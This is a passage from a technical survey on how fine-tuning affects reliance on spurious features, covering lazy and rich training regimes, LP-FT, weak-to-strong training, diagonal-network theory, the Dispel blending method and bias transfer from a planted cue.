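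The evidence that the size of the shift matters is also mixed. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10 did better on the close replica with full fine-tuning and better on STL with probing. Trivedi and colleagues also started from a pretrained ResNet-50, but found that full fine-tuning beat probing on both test sets, by 3 to 8 points. The amount of feature change doesn't predict the harm either. Full fine-tuning changed the features more on CIFAR-10, where it helped, than on Living-17, where it scored almost 10 points lower than probing. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means unchanged features, the features scored 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on Living-17 after full fine-tuning.

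LP-FT did about as well as the better of the other two methods in most of these comparisons. But on Living-17 and DomainNet, Trivedi and colleagues had to use very small learning rates and freeze the batch normalisation layers (which rescale features inside the network) to keep the model close to the probe.

DomainNet and Living-17 have no planted cue, so their results measure OOD accuracy, not reliance on a particular spurious feature. The digit experiment does measure reliance, but with only one pretrained network, whose features probably suited the photographs far better than the digits. If pretraining had favoured the cue instead, the linear example predicts that full fine-tuning would rely on it less than a probe or LP-FT would. Trivedi and colleagues' experiment doesn't test that case.

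## Does it matter whether fine-tuning reweights old features or learns new ones?

Full fine-tuning can change a network's features a lot or hardly at all, and theory predicts different effects on spurious cues in the two cases. In the lazy regime, the features barely change, so training mostly reweights those learned in pretraining, whereas in the rich regime training adapts the features to the task.

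### Lazy fine-tuning as a very large linear probe

If fine-tuning moves the weights $\theta$ only slightly from their pretrained values $\theta_0$, a first-order approximation describes the output well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. It depends on the input but does not change during fine-tuning, so its entries act as a fixed set of features, one per weight. Lazy fine-tuning therefore resembles linear probing, but with millions of features instead of a few thousand.

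The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are in these features:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

When gradient descent takes a step on a training example $x'$, the output for any other input $x$ changes in proportion to $K(x, x')$, which measures how similar the two inputs are. Each training example therefore moves the outputs for similar inputs towards its label, and the pretrained weights alone determine which inputs are similar.

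The earlier two-weight model, with prediction $\sum_i a_i w_i x_i$, shows what this means for a spurious cue. Its gradient is $w_i x_i$ with respect to $a_i$ and $a_i x_i$ with respect to $w_i$, so

$$K(x, x') = \sum_i (a_i^2 + w_i^2)\, x_i x_i'.$$

Suppose pretraining left both weights at 1 for the bird feature and at 2 for the background. Each feature is $+1$ for a waterbird or water, and $-1$ for a landbird or forest. The similarity between a gull in a forest and a gull on a lake is $2 - 8 = -6$. Because this is negative, a training step on the gull on the lake makes the network less likely to call the gull in the forest a waterbird. Rich training can change this measure of similarity for better or worse, but lazy training can't change it.

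### When do language models train lazily?

Standard NTK theory concerns extremely wide networks that start from random weights, so it doesn't automatically apply to fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to pretrained networks. The paper defines kernel behaviour as training in which the first-order approximation holds at each step and the gradients stay close to their pretrained values throughout.

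Their theorem covers prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, one adds a short sentence with a missing word and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The theorem assumes that the pretrained model approaches a perfect solution to the task as the network gets wider, in the sense that the derivative of the loss with respect to the output goes to zero on every example. Under some further technical conditions, fine-tuning then shows kernel behaviour, because the model has little left to learn. A new output layer with random weights doesn't meet the assumption, since its predictions start out wrong however wide the network is.

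Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 text tasks by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on 16 or 64 examples per class. They compared the fine-tuned model with a classifier that used only the fixed kernel. The table gives test accuracy with 64 examples per class.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment of film reviews | 89.7% | 89.2% |
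| CR: sentiment of customer reviews | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| TREC: type of question | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| MNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| SNLI: a similar task | 77.3% | 65.5% |

In this setting, the fixed kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score on 11 of the 14 tasks, all except TREC, MNLI and SNLI. That doesn't prove fine-tuning was lazy, since a fixed kernel might solve a task that the network solves in another way. The researchers also measured the two conditions directly, and eight tasks met both consistently. Their thresholds were fairly generous. For the first condition, the linearised model needed to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

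They attribute the failures to unsuitable prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and the prompts for MNLI and SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences for some examples. An analysis based on the kernel may therefore not describe fine-tuning on MNLI, the MultiNLI benchmark from earlier, where negation words are the spurious cue.

Even with a suitable prompt, fine-tuning may not be lazy. The kernel solved AG News, a news classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam, a widely used optimiser, did not show kernel behaviour, probably because the best learning rate was too large. Whether fine-tuning is lazy, and to what degree, therefore depends on the training settings as well as the model and task.

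A more recent paper makes fine-tuning lazy on purpose. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights. With a squared-error loss and a constant penalty, they prove that after training for time $t$,

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le 2L\,\|f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y\|\,\frac{1 - e^{-\tau t}}{\tau}.$$

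Here $L$ limits how quickly the outputs can change as the weights change, and $\|f_{\theta_0}(X) - Y\|$ is the pretrained model's error on the fine-tuning data. The penalty keeps the last factor from exceeding $1/\tau$; without it, that factor becomes $t$ and the bound grows indefinitely. The bound also shrinks with the pretrained model's error, which agrees with Malladi and colleagues' idea that a model that already does well needs little change.

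A second theorem bounds the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised version. The bound keeps growing with training time however strong the penalty is, so it doesn't guarantee that the two agree after long training. A very strong penalty also prevents the model from learning the new task well. The theorems describe how to make linearisation more accurate but leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model is lazy.

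Both conclusions about laziness carry over to LoRA to some extent. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with SGD shows kernel behaviour, LoRA with a large enough rank has almost the same kernel. This is because LoRA's gradients are random projections of the full gradients, and such projections roughly preserve inner products. In that regime, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA shouldn't by itself change which cues a model relies on.

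### How a probed output layer limits feature change

LP-FT trains a probe before fine-tuning all the weights. The last section attributed its effect to the probe leaving little error for fine-tuning to correct. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) identify the size of the probe's weights as a second reason.

They write the network as $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi(x)$ are the features and $V$ is the output layer. The kernel then splits into two parts:

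$$K(x, x') = \underbrace{\big(\phi_0(x)\cdot\phi_0(x') + 1\big) I}_{\text{from the output layer}} + \underbrace{V_0\, \Theta^{\phi}(x, x')\, V_0^\top}_{\text{from the features}},$$

where $\Theta^{\phi}$ is the NTK of the features themselves. Linear probing uses only the first part. In the lazy regime, one pass of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the features by

$$\phi(x) - \phi_0(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i,$$

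where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label of training example $i$ and the predicted probabilities.

Probing makes $\delta_i$ smaller for most examples, which by itself would reduce the change in the features. But it also makes $V_0$ much larger, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, even after every prediction is correct. The change in the features grows in proportion to $V_0$, but the resulting change in the output grows in proportion to its square. The network can therefore produce the same change in its output with a smaller change in its features. With a single feature, for example, an output weight of 25 instead of 1 means the feature has to move only a twenty-fifth as far.

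Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa-base on 13 text datasets. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text implies another, the norm of the output layer was 0.78 both before training and after ordinary fine-tuning, but 31 after probing. LoRA changed the features by an average distance of 10.6 when it started from a new output layer and 4.6 from a probed one. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the output layer before fine-tuning, and larger weights almost always led to smaller feature changes. This is good evidence that the norm matters independently of the probe's accuracy.

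Small feature changes can still have a large effect on predictions. On CB, another small inference dataset, the ratio of the output change caused by feature changes to the total output change was 0.20 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.00 for LP-FT. So although LP-FT keeps the features closer to their pretrained values, changes in those features account for nearly all of its effect on the output. How far the features moved is therefore a poor measure of whether fine-tuning changed a model's reliance on a cue.

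The formula for the features also suggests that LP-FT could improve the core features if there are enough minority examples, although Tomihari and Sato don't discuss this. A probe that relies on a spurious background classifies most majority examples correctly, so $\delta_i$ is small for them. The minority examples that it gets wrong have a large $\delta_i$ and contribute most of the feature change.

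The analysis covers only one epoch of training and assumes that the NTK describes that training, an assumption that may not hold for LP-FT. When Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base without a prompt, they started from an output layer trained by linear probing, as LP-FT does. On some of those tasks, the fixed kernel was up to 16 points less accurate than fine-tuning, compared with only 3 points with a prompt.

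### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, apply the lazy regime to data with a spurious correlation. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker teacher model labels the data used to fine-tune a stronger student model. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The student is often more accurate than its teacher, and Liu and colleagues ask whether this still happens when some groups are rare.

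The teacher trains on $n$ labelled examples, a share $\eta_\ell$ of which belong to the minority group. It then labels a larger set, with minority share $\eta_u$, for the student to train on. Liu and colleagues model both rounds of fine-tuning as linear regression on fixed features, which they interpret as the gradients of a lazy network.

The label depends only on $d_z$ core features, plus noise. A separate group feature indicates whether an example is typical, such as a cow in a pasture rather than a desert. It doesn't predict the label by itself, but its products with the core features do. These products stand for the background, which can be worked out from the animal and whether its surroundings are typical. Both models have the core features and some products, but the stronger model represents the group with fewer dimensions.

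The main theorems give the error on a test set with minority share $\eta_t$. They are easiest to read when the two models represent the group in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited data. In units of the label noise times $d_z/n$, the errors are then

$$\text{teacher: } p_T + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 M, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 M.$$

$p_T$ is at least 2 and grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses for the group. $M$ measures how clearly the teacher's features separate the two groups. The table shows the errors on the minority group ($\eta_t = 1$) for $p_T = 2$ and $M = 10$.

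| Minority share, labelled data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 4.5 | 1.0 |

If the teacher learned from skewed data, giving the student balanced data makes the student worse. One explanation is that a regression is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to. The student can't reproduce the teacher's group features, so in effect it averages the teacher's predictions over its own data. Those predictions are most accurate on average when the two models' training sets have the same mix of groups. A mismatch can make the student worse than its teacher. With shares of 40% and 10% and a balanced test set, this happens whenever $M$ exceeds $12.5(p_T - 1)$.

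Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They used five pretrained vision networks as teachers and students on Waterbirds and three similar datasets. When the teacher was trained on skewed data, students outperformed their teachers on average if the students' data were equally skewed, but this advantage shrank as the students' data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, more minority examples helped the student.

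To reduce the effect of a mismatch, they retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 21% (relative) across the mismatched settings.

These experiments trained only the output layers on frozen features, so they support the theory for linear probing but don't show that full fine-tuning behaves the same way. The theory also omits the main reasons to expect reliance on a cue. Its errors all come from noisy labels and limited data, and they vanish as $n$ grows relative to $d_z$, even if only 5% of examples are in the minority group. It can't explain why a network would rely on the background when it already has a good bird feature.

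### A model that can train lazily or richly

To compare the two regimes, one needs a model that can train in either. A diagonal linear network is probably the simplest. It gives each input coordinate its own pair of weights, as in the two-weight model, plus a second pair that enters with a minus sign:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = v_i^+ w_i^+ - v_i^- w_i^-.$$

The $w$ are first-layer weights, the $v$ are output weights, and each coordinate counts as one feature. The second pair lets a coefficient $\beta_i$ start at zero and grow in either direction.

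*Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) derives what fine-tuning does in such a network when pretraining starts from extremely small weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to other starting weights. Both papers study fine-tuning itself, unlike much of the theory of simplicity bias.

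Anguita and colleagues describe the weights before pretraining by their overall size $c = w^2 + v^2$ and their balance $\lambda = (w^2 - v^2)/c$. The balance ranges from $-1$, when only the output weights are nonzero, to $1$, when only the first-layer weights are. They train the network on the pretraining task until it has no error. Before fine-tuning, they reset every output weight to a value $\gamma$ and replace the first-layer weights in each of the two pairs with the sum across both pairs. The network now outputs zero for every input, and only the first layer carries information from pretraining. They then fine-tune the network until it fits the new data exactly.

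Many sets of coefficients usually fit the new data. Theorem 4.1 shows that gradient descent with very small steps reaches the set with the smallest total penalty $\sum_i q_i(\beta_i)$, where

$$q_i(\beta_i) = \frac{s_i}{4}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 + u_i^2} + u_i \operatorname{arcsinh} u_i\right), \qquad u_i = \frac{2\beta_i}{s_i}.$$

If the output weights restart at zero, pretraining enters through

$$s_i = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\beta_i^{\text{PT}}/c)^2}\right),$$

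where $\beta_i^{\text{PT}}$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ after pretraining. A larger $\gamma$ increases every $s_i$.

Nobody adds this penalty to the loss. It describes which solution training finds by itself. When $\beta_i$ is small compared with $s_i$, the penalty is about $\beta_i^2/(2s_i)$, so a feature with a large pretrained coefficient is cheap to use. When $\beta_i$ is much larger than $s_i$, the penalty is about

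$$\frac{|\beta_i|}{2}\left(\ln\frac{4|\beta_i|}{s_i} - 1\right).$$

This is almost proportional to $|\beta_i|$, and the pretrained coefficient affects it only through a logarithm.

### The trade-off between sparsity and reuse

Lippl and Lindsey introduced two measures of this behaviour, which Anguita and colleagues also use. The first is the $\ell$-order, the exponent with which the penalty grows in the fine-tuned coefficient. An $\ell$-order of 2 is typical of the squared (L2) penalty, which spreads weight over many features, while an $\ell$-order of 1 is typical of the absolute-value (L1) penalty, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

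The second measure is pretraining dependence (PD), the power with which the penalty changes as the pretrained coefficient grows. A PD of $-1$ means that doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the cost of using the feature, and a PD of 0 means that pretraining makes no difference. The two measures are related by

$$\text{PD} = -h\,(\ell\text{-order} - 1),$$

where $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much of $s_i$ comes from pretraining. A network can't therefore have the strongest preference for sparse solutions and the strongest preference for pretrained features at once. With an $\ell$-order of 1.5, for example, PD can't be stronger than $-0.5$. Lippl and Lindsey had found that the two measures always add up to 1 when pretraining starts from extremely small weights. Anguita and colleagues show that the sum can be anywhere from 1 to 2 in general.

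They distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | $\ell$-order | PD | Penalty | One way to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | $\sum_i \lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | $\lambda \to -1$ and $\gamma \to 0$ |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | $-1$ | $\sum_i \beta_i^2/\lvert\beta_i^{\text{PT}}\rvert$ | $c \to 0$ and $\lambda \to 1$ |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | $\sum_i \beta_i^2$ | $c \to \infty$ or $\gamma \to \infty$ |
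| Rich, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | In between | Intermediate $\lambda$ with small $c$ and $\gamma$ |

The lazy regime that depends on pretraining behaves much like a linear probe. The first-layer weights are large and the output weights start at zero, so fine-tuning mostly changes the output weights. In the rich regimes, the first-layer weights start small and both layers have to grow together, so the compound growth described earlier makes the leading features grow faster than the others. The lazy regime that doesn't depend on pretraining occurs when the initial weights are so large that they outweigh whatever the network learned in pretraining.

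Which regime generalises best depends on how the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are related. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics, and confirmed the results in simulations with 5,000 input coordinates. The lazy, pretraining-dependent regime did best when the new task used exactly the features that mattered in pretraining. A regime close to the rich, pretraining-independent one did best when the new task used entirely different features. The rich, pretraining-dependent regime did best when the new task used a small subset of the pretrained features. Lippl and Lindsey had called this last regime's behaviour nested feature selection.

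The effect of $\lambda$ depends partly on how the researchers reset the network. If $\lambda = -1$, the first-layer weights of the two pairs are equal and opposite after pretraining, whatever the network learned, so adding them gives zero and erases the pretrained features. Ordinary networks aren't reset this way, so changing the balance between their layers may affect fine-tuning less, or differently.

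### Two cues that always agree

The limiting penalties imply specific predictions for a spurious cue. Anguita and colleagues don't study spurious features, so the following application is only an illustration.

Suppose a core cue and a spurious cue always agree in the fine-tuning data, and the spurious one is 1.1 times as large. For an example with label 1, the core cue is 1 and the spurious cue is 1.1, so any coefficients that satisfy

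$$\beta_c + 1.1\,\beta_s = 1$$

fit the data. The data can't determine which cue is the right one, and the penalty makes the choice. Suppose also that pretraining gave the core cue four times the coefficient of the spurious cue.

In the lazy regime that depends on pretraining, training minimises $\beta_c^2/4 + \beta_s^2$. Each coefficient is then proportional to the size of its cue times its pretrained coefficient, so $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are in the ratio 4 to 1.1. Multiplying each coefficient by the size of its cue gives contributions to the output in the ratio 4 to 1.21, so the spurious share of the prediction is $1.21/5.21$, or about 23%.

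The plain L2 penalty does not depend on pretraining. Under it, the core and spurious cues contribute to the prediction in a ratio of 1 to 1.21, so the spurious share is 55%. Under the L1 penalty, the spurious cue supplies the whole prediction, because each unit of output adds $1/1.1$ to the penalty when it comes from the spurious cue and 1 when it comes from the core cue.

The table also shows the results when pretraining favoured the spurious cue 4 to 1. The "before" column shows the results of applying the pretrained coefficients to the same inputs. The last column shows the output when the core cue indicates $+1$ and the spurious cue indicates $-1$.

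| Penalty | Pretrained core to spurious | Spurious share before | Spurious share after | Output when the cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted L2 (lazy, dependent) | 4 to 1 | 22% | 23% | 0.54 |
| Weighted L2 (lazy, dependent) | 1 to 4 | 81% | 83% | −0.66 |
| Plain L2 (lazy, independent) | 4 to 1 | 22% | 55% | −0.10 |
| Plain L2 (lazy, independent) | 1 to 4 | 81% | 55% | −0.10 |
| L1 (rich, independent) | 4 to 1 | 22% | 100% | −1 |
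| L1 (rich, independent) | 1 to 4 | 81% | 100% | −1 |

Reusing pretrained features keeps the model relying on whichever cue pretraining favoured, which helps if that was the core cue and hurts if it was the spurious one. The penalty depends only on the absolute value of the pretrained coefficient, so a cue is just as easy to reuse if its coefficient had the opposite sign in pretraining.

The L1 penalty puts weight only on the larger cue, whether that cue is core or spurious. If the spurious cue were 0.9 times as large as the core cue instead of 1.1 times, it would get no weight, even if pretraining had strongly favoured it. In this example, rich training can therefore remove an inherited bias completely or create a new one, depending on a small difference in the size of the cues.

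These are limiting cases, and the exact penalty shows that real training might not get close to the L1 limit. When pretraining starts from tiny weights and the output weights restart at zero, the solution is

$$\beta_i = (1+\lambda)\,|\beta_i^{\text{PT}}| \sinh(m x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the size of cue $i$ and $m$ is the number that makes the prediction equal 1. With pretrained coefficients of 0.8 for the core cue and 0.2 for the spurious one, and with $\lambda = 0$, the spurious share is 24%, almost the same as in the lazy limit. It rises to only 36% when $1 + \lambda$ is 0.001 and to 53% when it is 0.000001. An advantage of 10% in size is too small for the rich regime to exploit unless the settings are extreme.

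If the spurious cue is instead twice as large as the core cue, its share is 50% in the lazy limit and already 97% when $1 + \lambda$ is 0.001. If this carries over to real networks, rich training is most dangerous when the shortcut is much stronger than the core feature, as a plain digit might be next to a photograph. That would fit the large effect of full fine-tuning in Trivedi and colleagues' planted-digit experiment, but nobody has measured how rich the training was there.

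As in the last section's linear example, the cues must agree on every training example. If they disagreed on even one, $\beta_s = 0$ would be the only exact fit in every regime, unless a larger network memorised that example.

A diagonal network treats every feature as separate, so pretraining on a feature makes only that feature easier to use. Lippl and Lindsey also analysed networks with a hidden layer and a nonlinearity, where fine-tuning can benefit from pretrained features that only correlate with the ones it needs. The same mechanism might lead a network to pick up a spurious cue that only resembles something it learned in pretraining, though they didn't test this.

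### Does the theory predict anything about real networks?

Anguita and colleagues tested the theory with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They pretrained the network on 98 classes, fine-tuned it to distinguish the remaining two, and repeated this with different random splits. To imitate the theory's parameters, they rescaled the initial weights of the earlier layers or of the whole network, or rescaled the output layer after pretraining.

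Smaller weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning in all three cases, although for the output layer they did so only with intermediate amounts of fine-tuning data. They also led fine-tuned networks to use fewer dimensions in their last layer, most of which were already present after pretraining. This is expected in the rich regime that depends on pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey had earlier found that shrinking all the weights before fine-tuning improved ResNets. It didn't help vision transformers, which already showed signs of selecting a subset of their pretrained features.

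The agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the theory. In the theory, the effect of smaller weights depends on how the two tasks are related. For example, shrinking the first layer relative to the output layer helps if the new task uses a small subset of the pretrained features but hurts if it uses all of them. Anguita and colleagues didn't control how many features the tasks shared or how many the new task needed. They also caution that ResNets have nonlinearities, many layers and batch normalisation, which the theoretical model lacks.

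The test images came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning images, and neither contained a planted cue, so higher accuracy doesn't show that the networks relied less on spurious features. In the two-cue example, the solutions under all three penalties fit the fine-tuning data perfectly and would have the same in-distribution accuracy, even though the spurious share ranges from 23% to 100%. A direct test would involve rescaling the weights of a pretrained network, fine-tuning it on images with a planted digit, and then testing it with the digits randomised. It would also require two versions of the pretrained network, one that favours the photographs and one that favours the digits.

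## When does a spurious feature learned in pretraining survive fine-tuning?

The last section described how pretraining makes some features easier to reuse than others when they appear in the fine-tuning data. This section covers cues that a network learned in pretraining but that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. A linear model doesn't forget such a cue during fine-tuning, even when someone has deliberately left it out of the data for that purpose.

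### When the new data never contain the cue

*Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Payani and colleagues, 2023) uses flames as its main example. If most pictures of lighters in the pretraining data show a flame, a network may learn to recognise lighters by the flame. Someone could then remove every picture with a flame and fine-tune the network on the rest.

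Take a linear model $f(x) = w_c c + w_s s$. The core cue $c$ always equals the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The spurious cue $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ when it points to one class or the other, and 0 when it is absent. With half the average squared error as the loss and very small steps, the weights change as

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = E[(y - f)\,c], \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = E[(y - f)\,s].$$

If $s = 0$ in every example, the second expression is zero however wrong the predictions are. Suppose pretraining left both weights at 0.5. Fine-tuning then gives

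$$w_c(t) = 1 - 0.5\,e^{-t}, \qquad w_s(t) = 0.5.$$

The fine-tuned model fits the clean data perfectly, so no test on similar data would reveal that it still relies on the old cue. If the cue returns after deployment and indicates the wrong label, the output for a clear picture drops from 1 to 0.5, which still has the right sign. The output for a blurred picture with $c = 0.4$ drops to $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which has the wrong sign.

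Xue and colleagues state in Proposition 4.2 that the weight on a cue absent from the fine-tuning data does not change, however long training lasts. This is for the same reason as in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, where fine-tuning couldn't change features in directions missing from the data. The limitation that kept good features from updating with the rest in that theorem preserves a spurious feature here.

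Under the proposition, the cue persists through fine-tuning but is not amplified. Its effect on the output stays the same, and its share of the output falls from a half to a third because the core weight doubles.

### When the cue is present but uninformative

If the cue appears equally often with both labels, it causes errors that gradient descent can correct. With $s$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the spurious weight follows $dw_s/dt = -w_s$, so it shrinks as $0.5\,e^{-t}$. If the cue appears in only a fraction $q$ of the examples, the weight shrinks as $0.5\,e^{-qt}$, because the other examples don't affect the weight.

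The table starts every case from weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Time is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Spurious cue in the fine-tuning data | Core weight at time 3 | Spurious weight at time 3 | Spurious weight in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In every example, unrelated to the label | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| In one example in ten, unrelated to the label | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0 |
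| In every example, right 95% of the time | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
| In every example, always right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the model has almost finished learning the core cue, but most of the spurious weight remains. A short fine-tuning run could therefore leave a rare spurious cue nearly intact even if the data are perfectly balanced. In the last row, the pretrained weights already fit every example, so fine-tuning has no error to correct.

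Xue and colleagues use the second case as a remedy. Their method, Dispel, takes a small set of pictures that contain the cue, such as lighters with flames, and blends them into pictures from every other class:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m)\,x + m\,x',$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the one with the flame, and $m$ sets the strength of the blend. The label stays that of $x$. Flames then appear in all classes and no longer indicate a lighter.

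Their Theorem 4.3 states that the weight on the cue goes to zero when a linear model trains on the blended data, but the published proof has a gap. It gives the cue the same value in every blended picture, and the model also has a bias term, a constant added to every output. A cue that never varies is indistinguishable from that constant, so the proof's formula divides by zero. In the running example, if the cue equals 1 in every picture and the bias starts at 0, training stops with a cue weight of 0.25 and a bias of $-0.25$. The two cancel on the blended data, but the model's output still changes when the cue disappears. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the cue's strength varies from picture to picture, independently of the label and the other features, which is a reasonable assumption for real flames.

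### Do neural networks behave this way?

Changing one weight in a deep network can affect its response to many inputs, so training on pictures without a cue could still change how the network responds to that cue. Xue and colleagues tested this with a small ResNet. They pretrained it to separate tigers and tulips from leopards and tractors, then fine-tuned it to separate only tigers from leopards. After 400 epochs of fine-tuning without tulips, it still put about 80% of tulips in the same class as tigers.

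They then replaced the right half of some tiger and leopard pictures with half a tulip, chosen without regard to the label. Accuracy on tulips fell to chance, and it fell faster when more pictures were altered. Accuracy on tractors, which the network didn't see during fine-tuning, stayed fairly high. The results reversed when they used half-tractors instead. This is a good test because the unseen class controls for general forgetting, although tulips are a whole class here and not an accidental cue.

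The evidence from ImageNet is more mixed. Xue and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. They compared its accuracy on lighters with and without flames, and on Rhodesian ridgebacks (a breed of dog) with and without collars. For lighters, they used a detection tool to filter the ordinary fine-tuning set, removing pictures likely to contain flames.

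| Network | Lighter, no flame | Lighter, flame | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 13.9% | 76.9% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.4% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on blended pictures | 30.3% | 61.2% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

Blending gave the highest worst-group accuracy in both classes, which the researchers take as support for their theory. For flames, however, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the gap between groups from 63 points to 17, although the proposition predicts no change. Blending left a larger gap of 31 points. The collar results fit the proposition better, since the gap was 43 points both before and after ordinary fine-tuning and 34 after blending.

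These gaps measure reliance only indirectly, because pictures with and without flames also differ in other ways. Much of the narrowing for lighters came from a 33-point drop on pictures with flames, perhaps because the fine-tuning set had so few of them. The researchers also used a visualisation tool to look for the attribute whose absence best explained the network's failures on lighters. That attribute still resembled a flame, mixed with other things, after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after blending.

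Blending is most useful when one group is missing. In a version of CivilComments without any non-toxic comments that mention Black people, a BERT model classified 17.9% of the worst group correctly. Deep Feature Reweighting (refitting the output layer on balanced groups) reached only 18.2%, because it had no examples from the missing group to balance with the others. Blending features from toxic comments that mention Black people into the other comments raised accuracy on the worst group to 62.8%.

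When every group exists but balanced examples are scarce, Dispel blends images within each class instead. With ten balanced examples per group, it reached 89.4% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 81.8% for refitting the output layer on the balanced examples alone. On CelebA, it reached 86.6%, compared with 72.0%. In both settings, someone has to know what the cue is and find examples that contain it.

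### Old and new cues together

Fine-tuning data usually contain spurious features of their own. Roh and colleagues address this case by combining Xue and colleagues' proposition with the earlier result that a model can learn spurious features from its training data. Their corollary is that if pretraining left a weight on one spurious feature and the fine-tuning data contain a different one, both affect the final model. In their example, a network that learned to rely on backgrounds in pretraining is fine-tuned to recognise ducks from pictures in which most ducks are white, and it may then use both the pond and the colour.

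Two spurious cues can together cause errors that neither would cause alone. Suppose fine-tuning ends with a weight of 1 on the core cue and 0.6 on the new spurious cue, while the old spurious cue from pretraining keeps its weight of 0.5. If only the new cue is wrong, the output is $1 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9$, and if only the old one is wrong, it is 1.1. If both are wrong, the output is $-0.1$ and the model makes a mistake.

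But relying on more spurious cues doesn't always lower accuracy. In the first section's 90%/95% example, training from scratch gave the spurious cue a weight of 0.67 and the other cue a weight of 0.32, so the model always followed the spurious cue. If the model also has an old spurious cue with a weight of 0.5, any two cues that agree outweigh the third. If both spurious cues become random after deployment, this model is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the one trained from scratch. The old cue is useless by itself, but when it agrees with the non-spurious cue, the two together outweigh the new spurious cue.

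Roh and colleagues found the harmful pattern in practice. They fine-tuned T5x, a language model, to recommend films and products, and tested it on 20 distribution shifts. It performed worse out of distribution than both the pretrained model and a model trained from scratch on the same data. This would be expected if the fine-tuned model had the weaknesses of both, but the researchers didn't identify the cues it used or change them in the inputs, so the result could have other causes.

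Roh and colleagues' remedy, LEVI, joins the intermediate layers of the pretrained model to a small model trained from scratch, in the hope that the two rely on different spurious cues. Plain averaging shows why this could help. If one model has weights of 1 and 0.5 on the core and old cues, and the other has weights of 1 and 0.6 on the core and new cues, their average keeps the core weight at 1 but halves the spurious weights to 0.25 and 0.3. When both spurious cues are wrong, the average outputs 0.45, whereas a single model with the full weights on both cues would output $-0.1$. This advantage disappears if both models rely on the same cue, a case that Roh and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

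### Planting a cue before fine-tuning

In most pretrained networks, nobody knows exactly which cues are spurious for a later task. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, got around this by planting one. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, kept the labels, and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted it to other image datasets that had no yellow squares. To measure reliance, they added the square to test pictures and counted how often a correct answer became wrong:

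$$\Pr[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\,],$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $T$ adds the square. A square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture, so the right comparison is with a network pretrained on ordinary ImageNet.

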